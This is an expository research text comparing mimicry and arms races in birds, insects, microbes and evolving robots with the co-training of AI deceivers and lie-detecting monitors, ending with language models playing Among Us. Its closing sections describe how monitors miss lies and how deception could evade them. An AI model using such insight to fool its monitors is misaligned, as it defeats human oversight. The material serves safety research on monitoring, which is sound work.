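Memory of past opponents matters most when several kinds of lie work equally well and the skeptic can't guard against all of them at once. In that case, a skeptic that trains only against the latest deceiver should show cycling in time-shift tests. Escalation is more likely if the skeptic also faces saved opponents and if skills learned against one kind of lie help against others. If the skeptic can also easily check whether statements are true, the deceiver should lie less often, and a growing share of its remaining lies should be about things the skeptic can't check.

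## Field studies of mimicry in birds and insects

Some birds, called *brood parasites*, never raise their own young. They lay their eggs in the nests of other species, called hosts, which incubate the eggs and feed the chicks. The cuckoo finch, an African brood parasite, lays eggs that resemble those of several small warblers, including the tawny-flanked prinia. A prinia that accepts a cuckoo finch egg usually loses all her own young, because the parasite's chick outcompetes them, while one that throws out her own egg by mistake loses one chick. The parasite is the deceiver, the host is the skeptic, and the host's own eggs are the honest cases.

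### Hosts that evolve away from their mimics

In *chase-away evolution*, the honest party changes its own signal so that it differs from its mimics' signals. Prinias can do this because they both lay the eggs that the parasite copies and judge which eggs to keep. Females whose eggs differ most from the parasite's lose fewer broods, so over generations the population's eggs should become less like them.

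Biologists rarely have the long-term measurements of both species needed to test this. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, used photographs of 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from southern Zambia, laid between 1970 and 2020. They scored the complexity of each egg's pattern from six features, such as the number of markings and how much they vary in size. They weighted the features so that the difference in score between a foreign egg and the host's clutch best predicted whether present-day prinias would reject the foreign egg.

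Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs, so greater complexity makes a cuckoo finch egg a better forgery and a prinia egg easier to distinguish from a forgery. If each species is adapting to the other, complexity should rise in both.

Across the two species, egg complexity rose by about 16% between the older eggs (1970 to 2002) and the recent ones (2012 to 2020). Prinia eggs were about 34% more complex than cuckoo finch eggs in the same analysis, so a rise of that size in the parasite alone would have closed a good part of the gap. Yet a classifier that used only complexity assigned 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the recent ones to the right species, compared with 50% for guessing. The cuckoo finch eggs had become more complex but were about as easy to tell from prinia eggs as before. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the host eggs had become more complex at a similar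 rate.

The evidence that the rates were equal is weaker than the evidence that complexity rose. The prinias' estimated gain trailed the cuckoo finches' by about 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% behind to 7% ahead. The data are consistent with either the hosts keeping pace or the parasites slowly catching up.

Dixit and colleagues also caution that their study is correlational, so something else could have changed both species' eggs. They think predators and climate are unlikely causes. The main predators at the site are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and infrared, and prinia nests are enclosed. A warming climate should favor simpler patterns with fewer markings, because markings absorb heat. Complexity also fluctuated within the 50 years. Small samples from some years probably explain this, but the researchers can't rule out other pressures.

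The researchers knew which species had laid each egg, because prinia eggs always carry fine scribbles of pigment that cuckoo finch eggs lack. Prinias still accept many cuckoo finch eggs, so they evidently make little use of this cue. A skeptic can fail to learn a reliable cue even when its mistakes are very harmful to it.

The parasite may lag behind its hosts because of how it inherits its eggs' appearance. According to *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host-parasite coevolutionary arms race*, cuckoo finches inherit their egg mimicry from their mothers alone. A female that specializes on prinias can therefore mate with a male from any lineage without disrupting her daughters' mimicry. *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* notes that this also prevents the parasite's egg-pattern genes from recombining, which slows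 their evolution, while prinias keep the benefits of recombination. It adds that the parasite's egg patterns may be simpler because the cuckoo finch began evolving them more recently than its hosts did, since its closest relatives lay plain white eggs.

Host eggs don't always diverge from those of their mimics. *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching* (Vikan, Fossøy and colleagues, 2011) compares the brambling and the chaffinch, two related finches whose eggs the common cuckoo can mimic. Hosts whose eggs match the cuckoo's should do worst, so host egg colors should split into two clusters, both different from the cuckoo's. The researchers found more of this split in chaffinches. Bramblings rarely breed in the same place twice. Of 1,945 adults marked in Lapland, only 11 were found again at the same breeding site, compared with 39% of marked chaffinches. Vikan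 and colleagues argue that bramblings arriving from areas without cuckoos dilute any local adaptation.

### Egg signatures and the two kinds of error

Each female prinia lays eggs that look alike but differ from her neighbors' eggs. Biologists call this an *egg signature*. Because eggs vary so much between females, any one cuckoo finch egg is a poor match for most clutches. *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, a comparison of 22 warbler and weaver species from Zambia, reports that signatures carry more information in species that parasites exploit.

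A host with a signature still faces the trade-off that comes with any detection threshold. If she tolerates less difference, she rejects more foreign eggs but also more of her own.

One host of the cuckoo finch, the zitting cisticola, seems to partly avoid errors in recognizing foreign eggs. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied four of the finch's hosts in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*. In 355 nests, they replaced one egg with an egg of the same species from another nest and watched for up to four days to see whether the owner rejected it. Prinia eggs vary continuously in color and pattern, whereas the eggs of the zitting cisticola, another small warbler, fall into six distinct types. These eggs are blue or white, with speckles or blotches, and the speckles can be dark or pale but the blotches are always pale. Zitting cisticolas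 rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of 38 of the same type.

The researchers then combined each species' rejection behavior with measurements of real cuckoo finch eggs. They estimated that zitting cisticolas would accept 15.2% of parasitic eggs and prinias 34.7%. Zitting cisticolas also had the lowest estimated rate of rejecting their own eggs, at 11.0%, though croaking cisticolas, whose eggs combine distinct colors with continuous patterns, came close. In the field experiments, only one of 90 zitting cisticolas rejected an egg of her own.

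Distinct egg types help hosts recognize foreign eggs, which is harder when eggs vary continuously across the host population. In that case, a host's own eggs cluster around one value, while foreign eggs are spread over the whole range, with many near hers. Each time she widens her tolerance to avoid rejecting an unusual egg of her own, she also accepts more foreign eggs.

If the population's eggs form two clusters with a nearly empty gap between them, a host can widen her tolerance into the gap and keep more of her own odd eggs while accepting few extra foreign ones. The number of foreign eggs she accepts jumps only when her tolerance reaches the other cluster. Dixit and colleagues simulated clustered and continuous populations with the same overall variance. At intermediate thresholds, hosts in the clustered population accepted fewer foreign eggs than hosts in the continuous one, without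 rejecting more of their own.

A host can do better by ignoring small differences and accepting only eggs of her own type. Since all her eggs are of one type, she never rejects them. If there are n equally common types, a foreign egg matches hers with probability 1/n. With six types, she would accept about 17% of parasitic eggs, close to the estimate of 15.2%. With two types, she would accept half, which is worse than a strict host can do with continuous variation, so the advantage depends on having enough types.

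These simulations may seem to break the limit that total variation distance (TV) sets on detection. The simulated parasites drew their eggs from the same distribution as the hosts, so TV across the population is zero, and an observer who saw a single egg without its nest could only guess. A host can compare the egg with her own clutch. With six types, her own eggs belong to her type with probability 1 and a foreign egg does with probability 1/6, while each of the other five types contains a sixth of foreign eggs and none of hers. For her, TV is therefore

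½(5/6 + 5 × 1/6) = 5/6.

A host that accepts only her own egg type reaches this limit exactly, rejecting five in six foreign eggs and none of her own. The parasite can copy the population's eggs perfectly and still fail, because it doesn't match its egg to the nest.

A comparison of four species can't prove that distinct types cause the low error rates, because some other trait of zitting cisticolas could be responsible. But the obvious alternatives don't explain the low rates. Stricter discrimination, for example, should reduce one kind of error and increase the other, but zitting cisticolas make fewer errors of both kinds.

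### Sharper discrimination or more variable eggs

A host can respond to good forgeries by judging eggs more finely or by evolving more varied eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared the two defenses in three Zambian warblers. They expressed the difference between any two eggs as a distance based on ten measures of color, brightness and pattern. They measured how varied a species' eggs are by the average distance between eggs from different females. They measured discrimination by the lower quartile of the distances for eggs that each species rejected, so a lower number means a more discriminating host.

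| Host | Variety among females' eggs | Distance that triggers rejection | Simulated rejection of cuckoo finch eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.651 | 0.467 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.461 | 0.374 | no parasite at the site |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.381 | 0.283 | 52% |

Discrimination was weakest in the species with the most varied eggs and strongest in the species with the least varied eggs. Prinias and red-faced cisticolas would still reject about half of the eggs laid by the cuckoo finches that target them. The comparison is rough because the researchers had only seven cuckoo finch eggs from red-faced cisticola nests. But it fits their argument that a host which already rejects most parasitic eggs through either varied eggs or fine discrimination gains little from adding the other.

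Both defenses probably have drawbacks. A more discriminating host risks rejecting her own eggs, and varied colors may leave some eggs less camouflaged or less protected from the sun. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, which covers 25 species, reports a similar division, in which hosts tend either to make their own eggs more alike or to make them more distinct from other females' eggs.

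Rattling cisticolas combine moderate amounts of both defenses. None of the 211 breeding records from the site included a cuckoo finch egg. Spottiswoode and Stevens think the species is probably a former host that has won its arms race, though they can't rule out that hosts occasionally removed eggs before anyone saw them.

### Hosts that learn from experience

The defenses above evolve over generations, but a host can also become stricter during her own life. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, tested this with American robins, a host of the brown-headed cowbird. They put a model egg in each nest, painted to resemble either a cowbird's egg or a robin's. A day later they removed it if it was still there and added a deep blue egg, a type that robins reject about half the time. Robins rejected 18 of 23 deep blue eggs after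 seeing the cowbird-like egg, compared with 9 of 20 after seeing the robin-like egg.

The researchers then modeled how such learning affects evolution. In the model, each host lays two clutches. She compares the two largest eggs in her nest, and the more they differ in size, the more likely she is to discard the larger one. Size stands for any feature of an egg's appearance. If she discards an egg from her first clutch, she tolerates less difference in her second. She never finds out whether the egg was foreign, so a host that throws out her own egg by mistake also becomes stricter.

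When parasites reached one nest in five, moderate learning led to more discriminating hosts and closer mimicry. Evolved discrimination increased along with learning, although one might have expected learning to replace it.

With very strong learning or more parasitism, the parasites' eggs evolved to be smaller than the hosts', which made the mimicry worse. This helped the parasites because the simulated hosts were suspicious only of unusually large eggs. When learning was very strong, hosts discarded so many of their own eggs that evolution began to favor more tolerant hosts. Xu and colleagues expect real hosts to change their criterion in such a case. Depending on how quickly they do, mimicry could keep worsening, fluctuate or stay close.

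### Why crude mimicry persists in insects

Many harmless insects resemble ones that sting or taste bad, which biologists call *Batesian mimicry*. Hoverflies that look like wasps are an example. The hoverfly is the deceiver, the predator is the skeptic and the wasp is the honest party. Predators attack poor mimics more often than good ones, so selection should keep improving the resemblance, yet some hoverflies look only vaguely like wasps.

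One explanation is *relaxed selection*. If attacking a real wasp is harmful enough, a predator does best to avoid anything that might be one. Crude mimics then survive nearly as well as accurate ones and face little pressure to improve.

Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested this with 30 people acting as predators. Each person saw 30 patterns of blue and yellow pixels and chose whether to attack each one. The "wasps" were about half blue, while the mimics ranged from 20% to 80% blue. Participants gained a point for attacking a mimic and lost one for attacking a wasp. Attacking a wasp also gave some participants a mild electric shock and the others a harmless vibration.

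Participants who risked a shock avoided cruder mimics than the vibration group did. The mimics they avoided differed from the wasps by about 5.6 percentage points more, and these participants also took longer to attack patterns that looked like wasps. Earlier tests had given mixed results. One that fed great tits mildly and strongly bitter prey found an effect in the predicted direction, but it was not statistically significant. Pike and Burman suggest that the penalties in such experiments were too mild. Their computer game shows that severe penalties can protect crude mimics, but it can't show how often this happens in nature.

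Another explanation is that predators have too little information. In *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, McLean and Herberstein (2021) studied Australian spiders and insects that mimic ants. They filmed 160 walks by ants, mimics and other small arthropods, then trained one classifier on all three groups and another on only ants and non-mimics, to represent a predator that has never learned about mimics. The first classifier recognized 74% of the mimics as prey, and the second recognized 56%. When the classifiers judged body outlines from above, the figures were 99% and 85%.

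The classifier with less training also seemed much better at avoiding ants. It mistook 3% of ants for prey, compared with 47% for the fully trained one. Part of this difference may be an artifact, because McLean and Herberstein tested the less trained classifier on the same ants it had learned from.

They also simulated a predator that learns only from the animals it attacks. It starts by attacking everything and gradually learns to avoid whatever resembles an ant. If it avoids a mimic, it never finds out that the mimic was harmless. The predator learned to attack more than 70% of mimics when they made up a third of all prey, but only 58% when they made up 5%. Rare mimics can therefore stay crude because the predator seldom discovers its mistakes.

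Predators might also leave crude mimics alone because they can't tell them from wasps. *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* (Taylor, Watson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with printed insects that ranged from fly to wasp, some of them closer to a wasp than any living hoverfly. The researchers fixed the models to the lids of small dishes and put mealworms in every dish except those with a full wasp model. After about ten days, wild great tits were opening the wasp dishes later than all the others, including those with models that were 75% wasp. The birds could therefore tell even accurate mimics from wasps when a mistake carried little risk. If birds leave crude mimics alone in nature, the danger of a mistake or too little practice is a more likely reason than poor eyesight.

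Other predators discriminated less finely. Mantises and crab spiders treated an insect halfway between fly and wasp much like a wasp, while jumping spiders did so only when it was 75% wasp. In a separate experiment with chicks, color had the most effect on how quickly the birds attacked, followed by size, with pattern and shape mattering less. A mimic can therefore stay inaccurate in features that its predators largely ignore. Resembling two kinds of wasp at once gave mimics no extra protection.

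### What hosts keep and lose without parasites

Diederik cuckoos parasitize village weavers in Africa. People introduced the weavers to Hispaniola more than 200 years ago and to Mauritius in 1886, and neither island has a parasite that mimics their eggs. On both islands, the weavers' eggs have come to differ less from one female to another and more within a clutch. In *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism*, Lahti (2006) asked whether the birds had also lost the ability to recognize foreign eggs.

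Weavers on Hispaniola reject fewer foreign eggs than weavers in Africa do, but they have kept the ability to recognize them. When Lahti swapped eggs within each population, weavers in The Gambia rejected 55% of the eggs that differed in appearance from their own, while weavers on Hispaniola rejected 15%. Foreign eggs are harder to recognize on Hispaniola because the eggs there have become more alike, so Lahti also tested the island birds with eggs painted in colors that are common in Africa and absent from the island. For a given difference in color and spotting, island and African weavers were about equally likely to reject an egg.

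Cruz and Wiley found that Hispaniolan weavers rejected about 15% of eggs that differed from their own. Some 16 years later, Robert and Sorci reported 68%, which they interpreted as rapid change in the birds. When Lahti applied each team's criteria to his own data, he got 15% and 64%, so most of the apparent change came from how the two teams decided which eggs counted as different.

Cowbirds are unlikely to have maintained the weavers' ability to recognize foreign eggs. *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism* (2008) dates the shiny cowbird's arrival on Hispaniola to the 1970s, and Lahti notes that its eggs look so unlike a weaver's that a weaver can reject them without fine discrimination. He suggests instead that keeping the ability does a weaver little harm, because a bird that never meets a foreign egg never has to act on it. Selection always acts on egg color, by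 contrast, because every egg has a color. Recognition may also depend on brain functions that the bird needs for other tasks.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes*, found a similar pattern in the red-billed leiothrix, a songbird that has lived in Hawaii without cuckoos for about a century. Females' eggs there had become more alike in some aspects of color. Birds in both Hawaii and China rejected every foreign egg in the nests they didn't desert, but these eggs were pure white models that looked nothing like their own, so the test could have missed a decline in finer discrimination.

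Parrotbills, another group of cuckoo hosts, also lay less varied eggs where cuckoos are absent. *Coevolution in Action* reports that the vinous-throated parrotbill lays both blue and white eggs in Korea, where cuckoos parasitize it, but only blue ones in Taiwan, where there are no cuckoos. The Taiwanese birds may never have laid white eggs, so this may not be a case of lost variation.

### How far the analogy with AI training goes

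Monitors, like hosts and predators, can make two kinds of harmful error. If developers penalize false alarms heavily, a monitor may let crude lies pass, just as a predator that risks being stung may avoid a poor imitation of a wasp. The monitor may therefore be able to recognize crude lies that survive training. Developers can test this by lowering its threshold and checking how many more lies it flags.

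The host also has more at stake than the cuckoo finch. It usually loses a brood if it accepts the finch's egg, while the finch loses only that egg if the host rejects it. Similarly, a model in training loses a little reward when a monitor catches it lying, whereas a single missed lie could do serious damage after deployment. The ant-mimic simulation suggests a further risk for monitors that keep learning. If developers establish the truth only in cases that the monitor flags, the monitor is not corrected for the lies it misses.

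Developers can change the honest signal too, as prinias have changed their eggs. They might require honest answers to include evidence that is hard to fake, and revise the requirement when lies begin to satisfy it. They could also compare each answer with a reference that varies from task to task, as the zitting cisticola compares eggs with its own clutch. This works for the bird because the parasite doesn't match its egg to the clutch. A language model that can read the reference for its current task could make a lie match it as easily as an honest answer. The reference would therefore have to stay hidden from the model or depend on whether the answer is true.

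The honest party is harder to identify in AI training. Prinias and cuckoo finches have separate genes, so prinia eggs can change while the forgeries stay the same. A language model's honest and deceptive answers usually come from the same parameters, so training that makes the honest answers more distinctive may change the deceptive ones in the same way, without widening the gap between them.

Shared parameters also mean that a monitor may not keep old skills as weavers do. The weavers' recognition ability survived a century or more of disuse, probably because an unused behavior does the birds little harm. In a neural network, the parameters that detect an old kind of lie may also help detect new ones, so training on new lies can overwrite the old skill even if keeping it would do no harm.

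Evolution depends on random mutations, whereas gradient steps move directly towards higher reward, so both the deceiver and the monitor improve faster in training. The cuckoo finch also inherits its egg mimicry from only one parent, a handicap that may have helped prinias keep pace and that a trained deceiver does not have. The stable gap in Zambia is therefore weak evidence that a monitor in co-training would keep pace with its deceiver.

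AI training also differs from evolution in having a designer. Dixit and colleagues, who studied the zitting cisticola, point out that selection can't directly favor a distribution of egg types, because the distribution belongs to a population and not to an individual. If parasites copy only the common types, a female with an intermediate egg may do especially well. Her descendants can then fill the gap between the types, even though the gap helped every host. Developers can prevent this kind of erosion, for example by keeping several monitors that rely on different evidence, even if each would score better in training by becoming more like the others.

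## Evolution experiments with microbes and robots

The Zambian egg collection goes back to 1970, but nobody can test whether a prinia from 1970 would have accepted a modern cuckoo finch egg. Microbe researchers can run such time-shift tests because they freeze samples as the populations evolve. They also start several populations from the same ancestors, which shows whether an outcome repeats or happened once by chance.

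Most of these experiments use bacteria and *phages*, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Experiments with phages provide the best controlled evidence on how two adapting opponents behave, although phages do not deceive. A bacterium's resistance corresponds loosely to a skeptic's ability to detect lies, and a phage's ability to infect corresponds to a deceiver's ability to fool the skeptic.

### Escalation in the test tube

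The phages in these experiments attach to a molecule on the bacterium's surface, multiply inside the cell and burst it. Bacteria usually become resistant through mutations that alter or remove this molecule. Phages regain the ability to infect through mutations in the part of the phage that attaches to the bacterium.

*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) describes a 2002 study by Buckling and Rainey in which the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2 evolved together. Over time, the bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages, and the phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria.

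Later experiments with the same pair show how researchers measure this. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, studied six populations in a rich broth and six in a broth with a tenth of the nutrients. They moved 1% of each culture to a fresh tube every two days, 12 times in all, and froze a sample at every second transfer. They then grew 20 bacteria and 20 phages from each of a population's six samples and tested every phage against every bacterium from the same population, for a total of 14,400 tests per population. In an arms race, phages should infect bacteria from the past more often than bacteria from the future. Five of the six populations in rich broth showed this pattern.

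Testing individual strains is more informative than testing whole samples. Lievens, Kühn and colleagues (2024) point out in *High parasite diversity maintained after an alga-virus coevolutionary arms race* that a virus population may infect many hosts because it contains several specialists, even if no single virus has a broad range. Likewise, a group of deceivers could defeat many skeptics even though no deceiver in it has become better in general.

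Phages also evolve differently when their hosts can adapt. *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution* compared phages that evolved alongside changing bacteria with phages that faced a constant host. The coevolving phages' genes changed far faster, especially those involved in infection, and their replicate populations diverged much more from one another. Populations that start out identical can therefore develop different attacks and defenses, which is a good reason to use cross-play as well as time-shift tests.

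### From escalation to fluctuation

*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) found that the arms race between the bacterium *P. fluorescens* and the phage Φ2 slows down. Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova (2025) report in *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* that the experiment ran for 60 rounds. Koskella and Brockhurst (2014), in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, describe two phases. For the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations, new resistance mutations spread through the whole bacterial population, and phage mutations that restored infection followed. After that, the range of phages that bacteria resisted and the range of bacteria that phages infected both leveled off.

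*Fluctuating selection* then became dominant. Phages that infect the most common bacteria do best, which gives rare bacteria that resist them an advantage. Those bacteria become common, phages that can infect them spread, and the process repeats. Both sides keep changing without becoming better against all earlier opponents.

The 2011 study attributes the change to the growing *cost of generality*, the harm to an organism from being able to deal with many opponents. Bacteria keep phages out by altering surface molecules that also have other functions, so the bacteria lose fitness. Phages with a broad host range seem to grow more slowly, though Koskella and Brockhurst note that researchers know less about why.

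In a hypothetical example, a mutation saves 4% of a bacterium's offspring from phages. The mutation spreads if it slows growth by only 1%. But if the bacterium already carries several such mutations and another would slow growth by 6%, a bacterium with the extra mutation leaves fewer descendants than one without it. Escalation then stops even though a stronger defense is available.

Dennehy gives evidence against the alternative explanation, that the right mutations never appeared. Some populations in the long experiment contained phages that could infect every bacterium tested, or bacteria that could resist every phage. The average ranges of infection and resistance still settled at intermediate values, so these generalists evidently didn't do well enough to take over.

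Bacteria lose old defenses because keeping them is harmful when the phages they stop are rare. This route to cycling differs from the one in gradient learning, where two learners can circle an equilibrium even if no skill carries a penalty. A monitor might face a penalty like the bacteria's if checking for every known kind of lie raised its false positive rate. Training would then favor dropping checks for lies that had become rare, and a hall of fame would help by keeping those lies in training.

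Short experiments can miss the change from escalation to fluctuation. After a transfer of 1% of the culture, the bacteria double between six and seven times to regrow, so 200 to 250 generations correspond to about 30 to 38 transfers. An experiment with 12 transfers covers only about 80 generations. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* also warns that fluctuating selection can look like escalation over short periods, because ranges may rise before they fall. A time-shift test over the first few rounds of co-training could mislead in the same way.

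The choice of test strains can introduce another bias. Lopez Pascua and colleagues first grew their phages on the ancestral bacteria, so any phage that could no longer infect the ancestor was unlikely to enter the tests. Such phages were rare in earlier work, so the bias is probably small here. But a time-shift test that leaves out agents that can no longer beat the oldest opponents will make cycling look more like escalation.

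### Races that stopped

Many early experiments, mostly with a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, ended after half a cycle to one and a half cycles. Koskella and Brockhurst count one cycle as bacteria evolving resistance and phages then evolving to overcome it. In each case, a resistant bacterium appeared and no phage evolved that could infect it.

Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin's explanation was that many mutations can damage or remove a bacterium's surface molecules, but few enable a phage to attach to an altered molecule or a different one. Dennehy reports their estimate for a 15-milliliter culture with a million phages per milliliter. Suitable phage mutants would arise at a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour across the whole population, or about one every seven years.

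Phages often survived in these cultures anyway, which could give the false impression that they were still adapting. Some susceptible bacteria probably lived in films on the vessel walls, where they supported a small phage population. When researchers prevented the films from forming, the phages died out. Deception could similarly persist during co-training if the monitor never checks some part of the model's work.

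Later experiments showed that phages can keep up for longer. Dennehy reports that the two sides went through at least four cycles in a six-month culture of marine cyanobacteria. Koskella and Brockhurst suggest that long cultivation in laboratories had left the early *E. coli* strain and its phages with less scope to adapt. The strain has several defects in a surface structure that many phages attach to. Even with this strain, an extensive arms race followed when a phage called lambda evolved the ability to use a surface molecule it had not used before. A race that has stopped can therefore restart when one side discovers a new approach.

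Lievens and colleagues studied a temporary arms race between a single-celled alga and its virus, which had occurred in three of four cultures in an earlier 90-day experiment. In the two cultures they examined, the algae became more resistant three times and the viruses expanded their host range twice. The third increase in resistance produced algae that resisted viruses from every point in the experiment.

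The resistant algae became dominant without driving the virus extinct. Resistance slows algal growth, so some susceptible algae survived and the virus continued to multiply in them. Viruses with different host ranges coexisted, and in one culture their numbers rose and fell sharply. Lievens and colleagues suspect that both fluctuating selection and chance caused these swings, because at some points only about ten infectious viruses of one type would have met a host cell in a day.

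### Robots that evolved to conceal food

A robot experiment comes closer to deception because the robots send and receive signals. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated 100 groups of ten robots in a square arena three meters wide, with food in one corner and poison in the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison.

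Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see. A simple neural network controlled each robot's movement and light, and 33 genes set the network's connection strengths. After each generation, the top-scoring 20% of the 1,000 robots supplied the genes for the next, with some mutation and recombination. The researchers ran 20 separate lines for 500 generations.

In a first version, the robots flashed blue at random and could not evolve to do otherwise. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the area near the food became brighter. The light accidentally revealed where the food was, and other robots evolved to approach blue light.

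Helping rivals find the food was harmful because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. The researchers also reshuffled the groups each generation, so a robot that shared its discovery gained nothing through relatives. In the second version, the robots' use of light could also evolve.

Mitri and colleagues measured how much the light revealed by ranking the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue. If p₁ is the share of time that the food lies in the bluest quarter, p₂ the share for the next and so on, the robot's uncertainty is

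H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and the information index is I = (ln 4 − H)/ln 4. It is 0 when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 when its position is fully predictable. If the food is in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, the index is 0.12.

The average index reached about 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell steeply until about generation 46. As signalers, the robots evolved to flash less, especially near food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never flashed near food, although 11.2% still flashed there more than half the time.

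As receivers, the robots became less attracted to blue light, but only after the signal had started to become less informative. Attraction increased until generation 36, which was 20 generations after the information had peaked, then declined until about generation 200 but never reached zero. The researchers scored attraction as the share of tests in which a robot approached a flashing robot minus the share in which it moved away. The average score settled at about 0.06, compared with 0.2 when flashing stayed random.

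The robots did not stop flashing near food completely, because selection against flashing weakened as the light became less informative. When blue light is a good guide to food, many robots follow it, so a robot that flashes while feeding soon attracts competitors. As the light becomes a poorer guide, fewer robots follow it and flashing does less harm. Selection against flashing eventually becomes so weak that new mutations restore it about as fast as selection removes it. Consistent with this, selection against flashing near food tended to be stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 lines.

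Mutation did not explain all of the remaining information. In a further run, the researchers cut the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots near food then flashed 8% of the time instead of 12%, but the light revealed about as much as before. The robots had also become better foragers, so more of them gathered at the food, which made up for each one flashing less often.

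The robots mostly concealed information instead of creating false beliefs, since blue light still weakly indicated where food was. This fits the functional definition of deception, which can include withholding a signal. The experiment doesn't show whether robots would evolve increasingly elaborate lies. University of Lausanne's *The evolution of communication in robots* lists a 2011 follow-up by the same researchers on how relatedness affects how reliable robots' signals are.

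### Conditions that prolong or end escalation

Plentiful resources favor arms races between bacteria and phages. Only two of Lopez Pascua and colleagues' six populations in poor broth showed an arms race, compared with five of six in rich broth. In three of the others, both resistance and infectivity varied over time without a consistent direction. In the researchers' mathematical model, scarce nutrients can make resistance more harmful to growth. They also support fewer bacteria and phages, so the two meet less often and resistance brings less benefit.

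Soil has a similar effect. In a 2011 study, Gómez and Buckling let *P. fluorescens* and its phage evolve in a soil community. The bacteria resisted phages from their own time better than phages from the past or the future, a sign of fluctuating selection. Lopez Pascua and colleagues note that broad resistance is much more harmful to bacteria in soil than in rich broth. The Scientist's *Evolution outside the lab* reports that the soil in the 2011 study was still simpler than natural soil, since the researchers had added only some of the common soil bacteria.

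More frequent contact between opponents can speed up an arms race or end it by driving one side extinct. Shaking a culture brings bacteria and phages together more often, which strengthens selection on both. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015) link this mixing to escalation in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*. But Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison (2016) found that mixing also made phages more likely to die out, as did scarce resources (*Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations*).

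Moving a few organisms between populations can also speed up escalation by supplying useful new variants. According to Koskella and Brockhurst, this works when less than about 1% of a population moves per generation. Above about 10%, the benefit disappears because the populations become too alike. Developers who exchange deceivers between training runs might face the same trade-off.

The outcome also depends on which part of the host the parasite exploits. Jdeed and colleagues describe an experiment with six phages and another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Phages that attached to molecules in its outer surface produced arms races. Those that attached to hair-like structures the bacterium needs for movement led to fluctuating selection, because losing the structures was too harmful to be a lasting defense.

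Facing two similar opponents at once can stop one side from adapting while the other continues. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, used two phages that differed at only eight places in their genomes. They ran 12 populations of bacteria with each phage alone and 12 with both, for six transfers. With either phage alone, the bacteria became more resistant and the phages more infectious. With both phages, the bacteria gained resistance by day 4 and then stopped improving, while the phages continued to become more infectious, so they could infect a growing share of the bacteria from the same day.

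A single mutation probably couldn't protect the bacteria against both phages. In a separate test, bacteria that had evolved to resist the second phage remained susceptible to the first, and only about half of those resistant to the first also resisted the second. But greater diversity doesn't always favor parasites. In another experiment with one bacterium and several viruses, more diverse viruses sped up the host's evolution, increased its resistance and shifted the dynamics from fluctuation towards an arms race. Castledine and colleagues also cite evidence that bacteria adapt more easily when they meet different phages one after another. So the order in which a monitor meets different deceivers may matter, as well as their variety.

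## Deception games played by AI agents

The robots in the food experiment could only reveal or conceal a location. Language models can also lie in words, and researchers use *social deduction games* to study how they do it. Each player in these games has a secret role. A small hidden team, the deceivers, tries to avoid discovery, while the majority, the skeptics, tries to identify the deceivers through discussion and vote them out. The record of secret roles is the ground truth.

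Researchers run these games in two ways. In a tournament, fixed models play one another many times, which shows how well each lies and catches lies. In a learning study, at least one side changes in response to earlier games. A tournament can show whether stronger models have a greater advantage in lying or in catching lies, but only a study in which both sides learn can show co-evolution.

### Separate ratings for lying and detecting

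In the video game Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks around a map while impostors secretly kill them. When a player reports a body, the survivors discuss who is responsible and vote to eject a suspect. In their paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games of a text version with 18 language models. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors. Each model received separate ratings as an impostor and as a crewmate.

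The ratings follow the Elo system from chess. An impostor with rating R that faces crewmates with an average rating of C has an expected chance of winning of

E = 1/(1 + 10^((C − R)/400)).

After each game, an agent's rating changes by 32(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the agent's predicted chance of winning. An impostor rated 1,600 should win 64% of its games against crewmates who average 1,500. It gains about 12 points for a win and drops about 20 for a loss.

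*Reasoning models*, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering, had much higher deception ratings than other models, but their detection ratings were about the same as those of smaller models without this training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection. In 400 further games between two models, Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor, and the much smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate.

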